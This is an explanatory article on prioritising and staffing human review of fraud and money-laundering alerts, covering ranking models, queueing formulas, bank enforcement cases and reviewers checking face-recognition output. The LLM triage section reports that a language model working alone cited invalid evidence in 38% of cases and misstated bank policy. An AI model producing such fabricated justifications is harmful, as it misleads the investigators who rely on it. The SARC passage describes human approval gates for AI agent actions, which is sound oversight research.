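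Teams tend to judge a review order by counting the suspicious cases near the top of the list. *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (Malik, 2026) describes two standard measures. Precision at K is the share of the first K cases that are truly suspicious, where K is the number the team can review. Yield is the share of all suspicious cases that the team catches by reviewing those K cases.

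A list of flagged cases can have high precision but low yield, meaning that most of the flags are correct but most of the laundering is missed. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, used a dataset of 9.5 million synthetic transactions, about 0.1% of them laundering, and trained models on the earliest 6.65 million. On a later test period of 1.43 million transactions, their best single model raised only 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. If laundering was as common in the test period as in the whole dataset, the model caught less than 5% of the laundering transactions in that period.

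### Better tracing, worse selection

An investigator has to decide which account to open first, then follow the money from it. Hong, Lim and Kim found in *DOiT* (November 2026) that a model can be good at following the money but make the choice of first account worse.

They started with a model that ranks accounts by their own transaction history, took its top K accounts, and added up to five trading partners for each. A graph neural network, which scores an account partly by the accounts it deals with, then scored this larger group, and its top K formed a second list. Because both lists had the same length, the network could add an account only by removing another.

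The researchers used three synthetic datasets, two first-stage models (CLeAR and CatBoost) and two graph networks, with ten runs of each pairing. These are the average numbers of guilty accounts among the first 100:

| Dataset | First-stage model | Original list | Reordered by Multi-GNN | Reordered by GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLWorld | CLeAR | 89 | 83 | 82 |
| AMLWorld | CatBoost | 39 | 42 | 44 |
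| AMLNet | CLeAR | 68 | 87 | 86 |
| AMLNet | CatBoost | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| HOFINET | CLeAR | 90.5 | 83.1 | 84.2 |

The graph networks improved the weaker lists but made the stronger ones worse. Yet on AMLWorld, where they removed guilty accounts from CLeAR's list, their scores ranked suspicious transfers better than CLeAR's did. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when suspicious transfers are nearer the top, rose by 0.033 with Multi-GNN and 0.065 with GraphSAGE. Hong and colleagues gave the networks and CLeAR the same four inputs for this comparison, so the gains didn't come from extra information about each transfer. On HOFINET the gains were 0.275 and 0.203, respectively.

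The explanation is that each new account replaces another, which may also be guilty. On AMLWorld, Multi-GNN brought about 31 guilty accounts into CLeAR's top 100 but pushed out about 36. CLeAR's list already had 89 guilty accounts, so nearly any replacement risked losing one. CatBoost's list had only 39, so there was much more room to improve it. An account can also help explain a flow of money without being a good place to start an investigation. For example, a suspect's employer might show where his wages came from, but opening a case on the employer would probably waste a review.

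Which list is better also depends on how many accounts the team can review. On AMLWorld, the networks' order overtook CLeAR's only when the list reached 3,916 accounts, out of a pool of 6,057. On shorter lists it found fewer guilty accounts than CLeAR's, and the shortfall grew to an average of 35 at a list size of 2,167. If a bank tests a new model at one list size and then hires or loses staff, the result may no longer hold.

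To remedy this, Hong and colleagues mix the two rankings. They choose the weights using past cases, at the same proportion of the pool that the team will review. On HOFINET, with 100 reviews, this kept the original order in every run and so avoided the loss, while the network still ranked the transfers. On AMLWorld, with 3,916 reviews, it gave Multi-GNN nearly all the weight and found about 25 more guilty accounts than CLeAR's order.

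The finding that a model can be good at one of the two abilities without being good at the other seems solid, but the size of the effect in a real bank is unknown. The labels are synthetic, and they count both the sender and the receiver of a flagged transfer as guilty, which may inflate the scores of a network that uses data about trading partners. Only three of the eight comparisons on AMLWorld and AMLNet passed the study's strictest statistical test, though both losses on HOFINET did. On AMLWorld, the rules that chose the candidate pool had already missed 63% of the guilty accounts.

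### Triage by language models

A language model can read an alert, the customer's file and the bank's policies, then recommend what to do. In practice, an alert it recommends dismissing goes to the bottom of the queue or leaves it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested a system that chooses whether to dismiss an alert, monitor the customer or escalate the case to an investigator.

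The system works like this:

1. A search tool gathers a small bundle of evidence from bank policy, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. Each item has an identifying number.
2. The language model recommends an action and explains it. It must cite the items it relies on and list contradicting or missing evidence separately.
3. A checking program confirms that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If not, the model has to try again.
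4. The system runs counterfactual checks. It changes a fact that the model called important, or removes a piece of evidence, and runs the case again to see whether the recommendation and the explanation change as they should.

The last step is meant to catch explanations that sound plausible but had nothing to do with the decision. If the model's explanation cites one suspicious transfer as the reason for escalating a case, removing that transfer should affect the decision.

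The main dataset had 20,000 synthetic alerts and over 16 million transactions, generated from a statistical model of a real bank's confidential data. Torres and colleagues also used a laundering simulator. They trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%. Their precision and recall figures imply the following results for every 100 truly suspicious alerts:

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Innocent alerts escalated |
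|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 355 |
| Model using summary figures for each alert | 66 | 91 |
| Graph neural network | 71 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 |
| The same, with counterfactual checks | 75 | 67 |

The language model alone did worse than either conventional model, and 38% of its citations were invalid, compared with 4% with retrieved evidence and 2% for the full system. Statements that misrepresented bank policy fell from 14% to 2%, and wrong numbers fell from 11% to 3%. When the researchers removed a key piece of evidence, the full system adjusted its explanation properly 76% of the time, compared with 57% without the counterfactual checks.

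The graph network alone, without any language model, achieved most of the improvement over fixed rules. The counterfactual checks added two correct escalations and removed about nine false ones, but without error bars it's hard to tell how much of that was luck. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used. They also had to translate the labels "suspicious" and "normal" into the three actions, which real banks define in their own ways.

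No investigators took part in the study, so it can't show whether a cited summary makes reviews faster. Review time matters for ranking because halving it doubles the loss prevented per minute. The extra model runs take time and money, so the researchers suggest using the full system only for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. A cheaper model would then decide which alerts get a careful explanation.

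### Cases at the bottom of the queue

Under any fixed ranking, the lowest-ranked cases can wait indefinitely because new arrivals keep going ahead of them. According to *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014), when a system runs close to capacity under a fixed cμ ranking, the queues for all the higher classes nearly vanish and almost the entire backlog is in the lowest class. A manager who looks at the average case may not notice how long the lowest-ranked cases are waiting.

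In a payments queue, many of those cases will be small. Suppose a woman with £250 to last the month is about to send £200, and the probability of fraud is 30%. A four-minute review would prevent £37.80 of losses, or £9.45 a minute, so her case ranks below A, B and C. Losing £200 could leave her unable to pay the rent, while the customer in case A might barely notice a loss several times as large. To rank her case above A, the bank would have to count each pound she loses as nearly three. It could weight losses by the customer's usual balance, but it would then knowingly let some larger frauds through and would have to justify the weights.

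Ranking cases by loss prevented per minute of review disadvantages people who take longer to help. If the customer in case B needs an interpreter and the call takes eight minutes instead of four, the loss prevented per minute falls to £18.90 and B drops from first place to last. A bank can avoid this by using the typical review time for that kind of case instead of predicting it for each customer.

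The same risk score often decides both whether a case joins the queue and where it is placed, so an error in the score can do damage at both steps. If the model has never seen the scam behind case B and gives it a 10% probability of fraud instead of 30%, B again falls to last place. Reviewers soon discover that a case with an inflated score is harmless, but a score that is too low can go uncorrected unless a random audit selects the case.

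One remedy is ageing, which raises a case's priority the longer it waits. Van Mieghem notes that factories commonly do this by speeding up orders that have waited too long. If the bank adds £5 a minute to a case's ranking for every hour it waits, the £200 payment will outrank a newly arrived case like C after 2 hours and 50 minutes, and one like B after 5 hours and 40 minutes. However, reviewers then spend time on cases that prevent less loss, and strong ageing pushes the queue towards first come, first served. Ageing doesn't help a payment with a one-hour hold, and if more cases arrive than the team can ever review, it only changes which ones go unreviewed.

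A bank can also reserve some review time for low-ranked cases. Suppose each reviewer spends 10% of an eight-hour shift, or 48 minutes, on them. If these reviews prevent £2 of losses a minute, and reviewing higher-ranked cases would have prevented £10 a minute, the policy costs £384 per reviewer per day. The true cost is lower if the reserved reviews uncover a scam that the model has been scoring too low, because the bank can then stop later cases as well.

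Small cases, or those involving customers in vulnerable circumstances, can have separate queues with their own reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a similar system for social media moderation. The system assigns each post to a queue based on its attributes, then ranks the posts in each queue by predicted severity, predicted views and review time. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue that suits their skills, such as the languages they speak. Reviewers can transfer posts that are in the wrong queue.

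Separate queues suit a bank that handles both held payments and money-laundering alerts, because a payment that expires in 12 minutes shouldn't wait behind an investigation that could start tomorrow. But one team may sit idle while the other falls behind. The bank can reduce this by letting payment reviewers work on laundering alerts when few payments are waiting, though it would have to train them for both jobs, and they would need to be able to pause an investigation when a payment comes in.

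## How many reviewers are needed and how long cases wait

The total waiting time depends mainly on how much work arrives and how many reviewers there are, while the order of the queue affects which cases wait. If a team is slightly too small, it falls further behind every week, and reordering the queue can't fix that.

Suppose a bank's model raises 120 alerts an hour and a reviewer takes six minutes on average to decide one. This handling time includes everything that keeps the reviewer from the next case, such as phone calls and the written record. The alerts bring 12 hours of work every hour, which would leave 12 reviewers with no spare capacity. Their utilisation, the share of reviewer capacity that arriving cases take up, would be 100%.

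With 12 reviewers, the backlog of alerts would tend to grow without limit over the weeks. Alerts arrive unevenly, so some reviewers sit idle during quiet spells, and they can't save that time for later. When a busy spell follows, alerts pile up and the team has no spare capacity to clear them.

### The Erlang C formula

The Erlang C formula, which takes its name from a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges, gives the average wait for a team with some spare capacity. Let λ be the number of alerts an hour, μ the number one reviewer can decide in an hour, n the number of reviewers, and a = λ/μ the hours of work that arrive each hour. The probability that a new alert has to wait is

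P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + X), where X = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a).

The mean wait is then

W = P / (nμ − λ).

The denominator is the team's spare capacity. Thirteen reviewers can decide 130 alerts an hour, which leaves a spare capacity of 10 an hour. P is 0.70, so the mean wait is 0.70 / 10 = 0.07 hours, or 4.2 minutes. A fourteenth reviewer doubles the spare capacity and cuts P to 0.48, so the mean wait falls by about two thirds.

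| Reviewers | Utilisation | Alerts that have to wait | Mean wait | Mean wait with 10% more alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | – | No limit | No limit |
| 13 | 92% | 70% | 4.2 minutes | No limit |
| 14 | 86% | 48% | 1.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 15 | 80% | 32% | 0.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 16 | 75% | 20% | 0.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

If alerts rise by 10% to 132 an hour, 13 reviewers can no longer keep up. The backlog grows by only two alerts an hour, which may go unnoticed on the first day, but after a week of round-the-clock work it reaches about 340. A manager who chose 13 reviewers because a four-minute wait seemed acceptable would have left almost no margin for error in the forecast.

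The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, that any reviewer can take any case, and that handling times vary widely around their average. Fraud alerts probably don't arrive independently, since one scam campaign can produce hundreds of similar alerts in an afternoon. Real waits would then be longer than those in the table.

Small teams need more slack than large ones. At 80% utilisation, cases wait an average of 0.6 minutes with fifteen reviewers but 10.7 minutes with two, because two long phone calls at the same time leave no one free to take the next case. This is a strong argument against dividing a small team into separate queues for each kind of case.

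### From seats to staff

The table shows the number of occupied seats. A seat staffed day and night must be filled for 168 hours a week. If reviewers on 40-hour contracts spend 28 hours a week on cases, after holidays, sickness, training and breaks, each seat needs six reviewers, so fourteen seats need 84.

The bank needs fewer reviewers if nights are quiet. If 40 alerts an hour arrive for eight hours overnight, six seats give a mean wait of 0.9 minutes, and the total falls to 68 reviewers. The night team is busy only 67% of the time, because a smaller team needs more spare capacity to keep waits short.

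At an invented cost of £45,000 a year for each reviewer, those 68 people cost £3.06 million a year and decide about 818,000 alerts, or £3.74 per alert. About 65p of that pays for reviewers' idle time, which is useful because it keeps waits short. Adding a fourteenth daytime seat takes four more staff, costs £180,000 a year and cuts the mean daytime wait by nearly three minutes. Adding a sixteenth costs the same but cuts the wait by only 20 seconds.

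On the same working pattern, the 1.3 million hours estimated earlier for reviewing British payment alerts would fully occupy about 900 people. Keeping waits short would require more reviewers than that.

Even with unlimited reviewers and no wait, a six-minute review takes 36 times as long as a ten-second payment. A person can therefore decide an instant payment only if the bank holds it first. UK banks may hold a payment for up to four business days when they have grounds for suspicion. Without a hold, the model has to decide alone, and people can influence the decision only by setting the model's thresholds in advance.

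### When the hold runs out first

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) formally ties staffing to deadlines in a design for controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as placing orders. Its rule for human review would suit any review gate. For each kind of action sent to a person, the designer must declare a reversal window, and the mean wait given by the Erlang C formula must be shorter than that window. If nobody decides in time, the system refuses the action.

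In Besanson's example, an agent wants to place a purchase order for €50,000 or more. The system suspends the order for up to 600 seconds so that a manager can approve, change or deny it. If the manager doesn't respond in time, the system denies the order. The order hasn't been placed yet, so there is nothing to reverse, and the 600 seconds only limits how long the order can wait.

The hypothetical team of 13 passes this test because its mean wait is 4.2 minutes, well below ten. But about 13% of alerts would still be in the queue after ten minutes. The test also excludes review time, although the ten-minute limit runs until the manager decides. With the six-minute reviews included, 41% of alerts would still be undecided after ten minutes.

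Adding reviewers helps only up to a point. With 16 reviewers, 20% of alerts would still miss the deadline, nearly all because the review itself took too long. Under the formula, 19% of reviews take more than ten minutes, which may be an overestimate. A better requirement would be for reviewers to decide a high share of cases, such as 95%, before the hold expires. That would require a hold of about 18 minutes with 16 reviewers or 26 minutes with 13.

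When the wait is too long, Besanson suggests adding reviewers, escalating earlier or blocking the action without review. Escalating earlier gives reviewers more time with each case, but it lengthens the queue if it also sends them more cases. He accepts that reviewers do worse when they receive too many escalations, so the number of cases sent to them has to depend on how many they can handle.

His simulation did not test the default under heavy load. It used two reviewers with a six-minute handling time and about 42% utilisation, for which the formula gives a mean wait of 1.3 minutes. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens to refused cases when the queue is badly overloaded.

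### Refusal as the default

Besanson argues that held actions should be refused when time runs out, because if they go ahead, human review stops working whenever the team is busy. A criminal could cause this deliberately by sending enough suspicious payments to fill the queue and waiting for the rest to go through.

But most held payments are legitimate. With 13 reviewers, 49 alerts an hour are not decided within ten minutes. If 3% of alerts are fraudulent, which is roughly the British ratio, refusing those payments by default stops one or two frauds an hour but also blocks about 48 legitimate payments.

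The cost comparison used earlier to set thresholds can also choose the default, which should be whichever of release and refusal costs less on average. If 90% of the money would be unrecoverable, a 3% probability of fraud gives these figures:

| Payment | Cost of refusing a legitimate one | Average cost of refusal | Average cost of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 transfer | £40 | £39 | £54 |
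| £45,000 house deposit | £3,000 | £2,910 | £1,215 |

Refusal is the cheaper default for the £2,000 transfer, but release is cheaper for the house deposit, even though the deposit is much larger and equally hard to recover. This result depends on the invented £3,000 figure. If the couple could try again on Monday without losing the house, refusal would cost them far less and probably be the better default. A bank could also ask customers when their payments must arrive and send reviewers the urgent cases first.

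The effect of refusal also depends on which action the review gate controls. If a model proposes to freeze an account and time runs out, refusal leaves the account open. HMRC's child benefit programme instead stopped payments first and made families wait for someone to check. If Besanson's rule had applied to the proposed suspensions, the families would have kept their benefit until a person made a decision.

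So his default keeps things as they are. That works well when waiting is harmless but a mistaken action would do harm, as with most large purchase orders. It works badly for a customer who can't get into her account, because she stays locked out.

### The price of one more case

A bank can keep some holds from expiring by sending fewer cases to review when the queue is long. To decide how many fewer, it needs to know the value of one more unit of review capacity, called the shadow price of capacity.

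The Erlang C formula gives a rough value for the shadow price. If 13 reviewers receive 121 alerts an hour instead of 120, the extra alert adds about 83 minutes of waiting in total. About five of those minutes are its own wait, and the rest is added to other cases. With 16 reviewers, the extra alert adds only about three minutes in total. If each minute of waiting costs 25p, the shadow price is about £21 with 13 reviewers and 83p with 16. The £20 used earlier to set the review band would therefore suit the team of 13 but be far too high for the team of 16.

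Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, use the shadow price to adjust the threshold continually. In their model, each case has a score s from 0 to 1 for how likely the automated decision is to be wrong. The system sends the case to a reviewer if

expected cost of an automated error ≥ cost of the review + shadow price.

The best policy is provably always to send a case to review when its score exceeds a single threshold, which rises with the number of cases in the queue. A free reviewer can look at a case of moderate risk without delaying anyone. When 50 cases are waiting, the same review delays all of them, so the system should accept the automated decision and keep the reviewer for riskier cases. This also stabilises the queue, because fewer cases join it as it gets longer.

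The model also allows for what Wang and Rachev call reliability drift, periods when the automated system makes costlier errors at the same score. For example, criminals may have found a new method that the system doesn't detect. Retraining the system can take from hours to weeks, and the bank has to keep making decisions in the meantime.

Drift pushes the threshold in two opposite directions. Automated errors cost more, which lowers the threshold so that more cases are reviewed. But the bank also expects more cases to need review in the coming hours, which raises the shadow price of review capacity and, with it, the threshold. The threshold falls only if the first effect is larger.

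The costs in their simulation make this easier to see. An automated decision with score s has an expected cost of 50s² in normal times and 100s² during drift, and a review costs 2. The table shows the resulting thresholds at two illustrative shadow prices:

| Shadow price | Normal: review above | Share reviewed | During drift: review above | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
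| 6 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.28 | 46% |

If drift also raised the shadow price from 6 to 16, the threshold would be 0.42, slightly higher than in normal times. The system would then review fewer cases even though its automated decisions had become less reliable.

Wang and Rachev rule this out by assuming that drift raises the cost of automated errors by at least as much as it ever raises the shadow price. As written, this assumption must hold for every score, including zero. In their simulation, drift adds nothing to the cost of a case with a score of zero, so the assumption holds only if drift never raises the shadow price. Their graph still shows the threshold falling during drift, which suggests the assumption is stricter than necessary.

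### When no threshold is good enough

Raising the threshold always shortens the queue, but if it is too high, the system accepts automated decisions that the bank considers too risky. Wang and Rachev therefore set one maximum safe threshold for normal times and another for periods of drift. Cases above the maximum in force must go to a reviewer, however long the queue is.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments an hour. To stay within its safety limit, it must review at least 100 of them an hour in normal times and 250 during drift, which is present a fifth of the time. The required reviews average 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130 an hour. If the reviewers can decide fewer than 130 cases an hour, any policy, whatever its threshold, will either break the safety limit or let the queue grow indefinitely. The bank then has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer payments.

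Having enough capacity on average keeps the queue stable in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't prevent long waits. Fourteen reviewers can decide 140 cases an hour, which satisfies the condition, but during one 24-hour period of drift they fall behind by 110 cases an hour and build up a backlog of 2,640. The team then needs almost three more days to clear it. A case at the back of that queue waits about 19 hours, so a one-hour hold on a payment would expire long before a reviewer reached the case.

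These results come from a theoretical model, which assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or slow down and that the bank knows immediately when drift begins. In practice, banks often discover fraud late.

The simulation is also less reliable than the proofs. Wang and Rachev give the team five reviewers who each finish 1.2 cases a minute, so its capacity should be 6 cases a minute, but they state it as 7.5. This matters because at a shadow price of zero, an average of about 6.8 cases a minute would go to review, which is more than a capacity of 6 can handle but within 7.5.

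They report that their policy cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed threshold, from 58.37 to 26.05. Most of that reduction came from responding to queue length, since a policy that did this but ignored drift had a cost of 27.00. Responding to drift as well reduced costs by only another 3.5%, but it lowered severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%. They attribute "massive queues" to the fixed threshold, but in their table it has the shortest average queue of the three policies, at 0.22 cases.

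The idea that a busy team should be more selective seems sound, but it can be unfair to customers. Two people could make identical payments, one on a quiet morning and the other during a rush, and only the first would get a review. A bank might therefore apply the moving threshold only to decisions it can reverse.

### When faster reviews lengthen the wait

Making each review quicker, for example by having a language model draft a recommendation for the reviewer to check, can also shorten a queue. But *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that this kind of help can make cases wait longer even when it cuts the average handling time.

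Reviewers can check a correct draft quickly, but if they miss an error, the case may return as a complaint or a correction that takes much longer than the original work. The average time per case can fall even as a few cases become very slow and delay those queued behind them.

For a single reviewer, the mean wait is

W = λE[T²] / (2(1 − λE[T])),

where T is the total human time a case takes, including any later correction. E[T] is its average and E[T²] is the average of its square. Squaring gives long cases extra weight: one case of three hours adds nine to the sum, while three cases of one hour add only three.

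In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, manual work takes an hour on average and doesn't vary much. With AI help, every case takes half an hour to check, but an error escapes in 15% of cases and correcting it takes about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The mean total falls to 0.85 hours, or 51 minutes. Putting their figures into the formula gives these waits:

| Cases an hour | Mean wait, manual | Mean wait, with AI help |
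|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

AI help lengthens the wait when the reviewer is less busy and shortens it when manual review is near capacity. At that point, even a small reduction in average work greatly increases spare capacity. The paper's conclusion suggests that the danger of longer waits is greatest in systems already near capacity, but its example shows the opposite.

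The harm is also smaller when measured by the total time until a case is finished. At 0.5 cases an hour, the wait plus the work takes 1 hour 33 minutes either way. At other arrival rates in this example, the AI route is never more than about a minute slower overall. But a customer with a payment on hold may care a lot about how soon someone starts reviewing it.

AI help can also stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing, but only if it reduces the total human time per case, including checking and corrections. The 13 reviewers facing 132 alerts an hour need the average handling time to fall from 6 minutes to below 5.91. If AI-assisted reviews take 5.1 minutes in total, the team has to use them for just over 10% of alerts to stop the backlog growing, and for more to keep waits short. If they take 6.5 minutes including corrections, using them more makes the backlog grow faster.

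A bank could easily miss those corrections. If the fraud team wrongly dismisses an alert, the extra work may go to the complaints department months later, while the fraud team's figures still show a saving. For an irreversible payment, correction may be impossible. The model includes the hours people spend dealing with an error but not the money the victim lost.

Congestion also affects how carefully reviewers check drafts. In a second part of the model, reviewers glance at a draft, estimate how likely it is to contain an error, and then decide whether to look more closely. When risky drafts became more common in one example, the estimated risk at which checking was worthwhile rose from about 11% to 33%. Checking the riskier drafts left reviewers less time for the rest, so they let more of the moderately risky ones through. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that reviewers respond rationally to the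 queue, so this happens in their model without carelessness or fatigue.

They use no field data and treat the whole team as a single reviewer. Their result gives a bank good reason to record the full range of handling times, and to attach later corrections to the original case, before concluding that an AI tool has saved time.

### Backlogs and capped alerts

Reviewers have to decide on a held payment by the time the hold expires. Nothing similar forces a decision on a money-laundering alert, so a backlog can grow for years without customers noticing. Nahimana and Gaba cite estimates that rule-based monitoring systems often have false positive rates above 90% to 95%, so most alert reviews produce no report.

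Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had about 18,000 unreviewed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020, according to its *Consent Order* (2025) with NYDFS, New York's financial regulator. The regulator attributes this partly to Block's failure to predict how customer growth would affect alerts and staffing. New monitoring tools also raised more alerts, which shows that better detection can create a backlog if a company doesn't hire enough reviewers.

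The order doesn't include the number of reviewers Block had. If each alert took 30 minutes (an invented figure), reviewing the 151,000 added to the backlog would have taken about 75,000 hours, or about 26 more reviewers for two years. That is a small number for a company whose revenue reached $21.9 billion in 2023. A fairly small shortage may have created the backlog because it lasted so long, as with the 13 reviewers who fell behind by two alerts an hour.

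Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days after an alert to recommend whether to report the customer's activity to the authorities. Between February 2021 and September 2022, on average, an investigation began 70 days after the alert and Block filed its report after 129 days. More than half the delay came before the investigation started. Some reports took over a year, and suspicious activity could continue on the platform in the meantime.

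Block paid a $40 million penalty and agreed to a year of independent monitoring, including a check of its plans to prevent new backlogs. The penalty also covers failings in identity checks, cybersecurity and customer disclosures, so the total doesn't show how much Block paid for the backlog alone.

U.S. Bank avoided a large queue by capping the number of alerts. From 2009 to 2014, it based the cap on staffing levels and resources, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against US Bancorp*. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, also found that the bank had inadequate staffing and outdated systems. In a later case against one of the bank's officials, FinCEN said the bank had too few people to review even the reduced number of alerts. Subordinates and regulators had warned the official that the cap was dangerous.

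FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million. The total across four agencies was $613 million, according to *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

U.S. Bank's cap looks a lot like Wang and Rachev's advice to review fewer cases when the queue is long. Nahimana and Gaba similarly argue that a system that raises more alerts than investigators can handle is unusable, however accurate it is. But Wang and Rachev's threshold comes back down when the queue shortens and never goes above the safety limit, whereas U.S. Bank kept its cap for years. If compulsory work exceeds capacity for that long, Wang and Rachev's model implies that the bank needs more reviewers or fewer transactions.

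TD Bank failed at an earlier stage. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it didn't monitor 92% of its transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. Prosecutors said senior executives enforced a budget rule known inside the bank as a "flat cost paradigm", as ABA Banking Journal's *United States v. TD Bank* reports. Spending on money-laundering controls stayed flat even though there were too few staff, according to JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN*.

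FinCEN found that, as a result, the bank failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. TD pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and its penalties across all agencies totaled about $3.09 billion, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024).

A short queue is poor evidence that a bank has enough reviewers, because a transaction that never raises an alert doesn't appear in any queue. Block's shortage was easier to see because it produced a backlog that anyone with access to its systems could count. Random audits of transactions that raised no alert can reveal what a cap or a gap in monitoring misses. If suspicious activity is almost as common just below the alert threshold as just above it, the bank has probably set the threshold to suit its staffing.

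## How often reviewers catch the error

A team can decide every case before its hold expires and still stop very little fraud. How much it stops depends on how often reviewers correct the model's wrong decisions and how often they overturn its right ones. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that common assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions are far too optimistic (EDPS, 2025). Most of the experiments on faces and fraud support this, but the evidence from lending is more mixed.

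### What to measure

Three measurements matter:

- **Errors caught:** the share of the model's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects.
- **Correct decisions overturned:** the share of the model's right decisions that he changes to wrong ones.
- **Combined accuracy:** how often the final decision is right, compared with the model alone and the reviewer alone.

Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer sees its recommendation on each one. Here are three possible reviewers:

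| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct decisions overturned (of 950) | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Careful | 20 | 10 | 960 |
| Suspicious | 30 | 60 | 920 |

The reviewer who always agrees is 95% accurate, but the bank would have got the same 950 cases right without him. At six minutes a case, it has paid for 100 hours of his work. He is an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The suspicious reviewer catches the most errors but still leaves the bank worse off.

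If the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer catches a share k of its errors and overturns a share w of its correct decisions, he improves accuracy by

ke − w(1 − e).

A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors of a 95% accurate model adds nothing if he also overturns more than 2.1% of its correct decisions. With a 99% accurate model, the limit falls to 0.4%. The better the model gets, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. (The limit is looser for wrongful refusals if a missed fraud costs much more.)

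The bank also needs to know how the reviewer performs without the model. If the careful reviewer would get 970 cases right alone, the recommendations are making him worse. The bank needs a lot of cases to measure this, because catching 20 errors out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 28% to 54%.

### Matching faces

Comparing a face with a photograph is a useful test of reviewers because the right answer is known. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed the student in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos of someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

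The task was easier than real work in some ways. The genuine photos were only a few days old. The researchers also had to pick each "impostor" from a small, varied group of students, while a real criminal can look for a victim who resembles him.

Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photos, some from passports and driving licences. Across both groups, people wrongly judged about 29% of the matching pairs to be different people and about 11% of the mismatched pairs to be the same person. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall. Their experience, which averaged more than eight years, didn't predict their accuracy in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right.

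NIST allows face-matching software to accept at most one impostor in 10,000, whereas the officers accepted 14 in 100. The comparison is unfair to the officers because the researchers chose lookalikes as impostors. Even so, the gap is so large that a bank should be wary of letting a reviewer overrule a good face match on appearance alone. Reviewers are more useful for things the software can't do, such as asking why an applicant's surname has changed.

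Searching for duplicate accounts is even harder. The software returns a list of similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day made errors on about half of them and did no better than untrained students. NIST requires a person to confirm a duplicate, but this protects twins only if that person can tell them apart.

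Some people are much better than others at matching faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) found that forensic examiners, who compare faces for the courts, and "super-recognisers", who have a natural talent for faces, both beat students on a difficult test. The best of the four algorithms they tested, from 2017, scored above the median examiner.

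The researchers then combined judgements by averaging the separate ratings from each examiner or algorithm. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined, probably because people and software make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 super-recognisers, 16 examiners and 10 neural networks, and found similarly high accuracy but very different habits. The super-recognisers were quick, confident and inclined to answer "same person", while the examiners were slow and favoured neither answer.

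### When the reviewer sees the software's answer

The reviewer usually sees the machine's answer and has the final say. Results are much less encouraging in this setup than when separate judgements are averaged.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues showed 160 pairs of faces to 110 Londoners in two experiments. Only 16 pairs were mismatches. Participants judged each pair unaided, then saw the software's answer and judged it again. The software made no errors on these pairs, and the researchers had told participants it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Participants improved with its help but often overruled it, and none reached 100% accuracy.

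Because the model in this experiment was perfect, reviewers had no errors to catch and could only make the results worse or leave them unchanged. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic model, FaceNet, in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. FaceNet dates from 2015 and judged 92.9% of their pairs correctly. Seeing its answers made the 94 participants more accurate on average, but not as accurate as FaceNet alone. When its answer was wrong, they were less accurate than people usually were without advice.

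The software may not have caused all of that drop. Mueller and colleagues point out that people and software tend to find the same pairs difficult, so participants might have struggled with these pairs anyway. There were also only 14 such pairs. Performance varied a lot between participants, and between 30 and 40 of them beat FaceNet in each condition, including 30 in the condition without advice.

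It is unclear whether reviewers should see a similarity score or only a verdict. Mueller and colleagues found no difference in people's ability to tell faces apart, but those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more likely to answer "match" and missed more impostors. People who saw a score were more cautious when it was close to the threshold. In a later experiment with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues found that adding a score to the verdict raised accuracy by about one percentage point but did not help when the verdict was wrong.

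### Rare impostors

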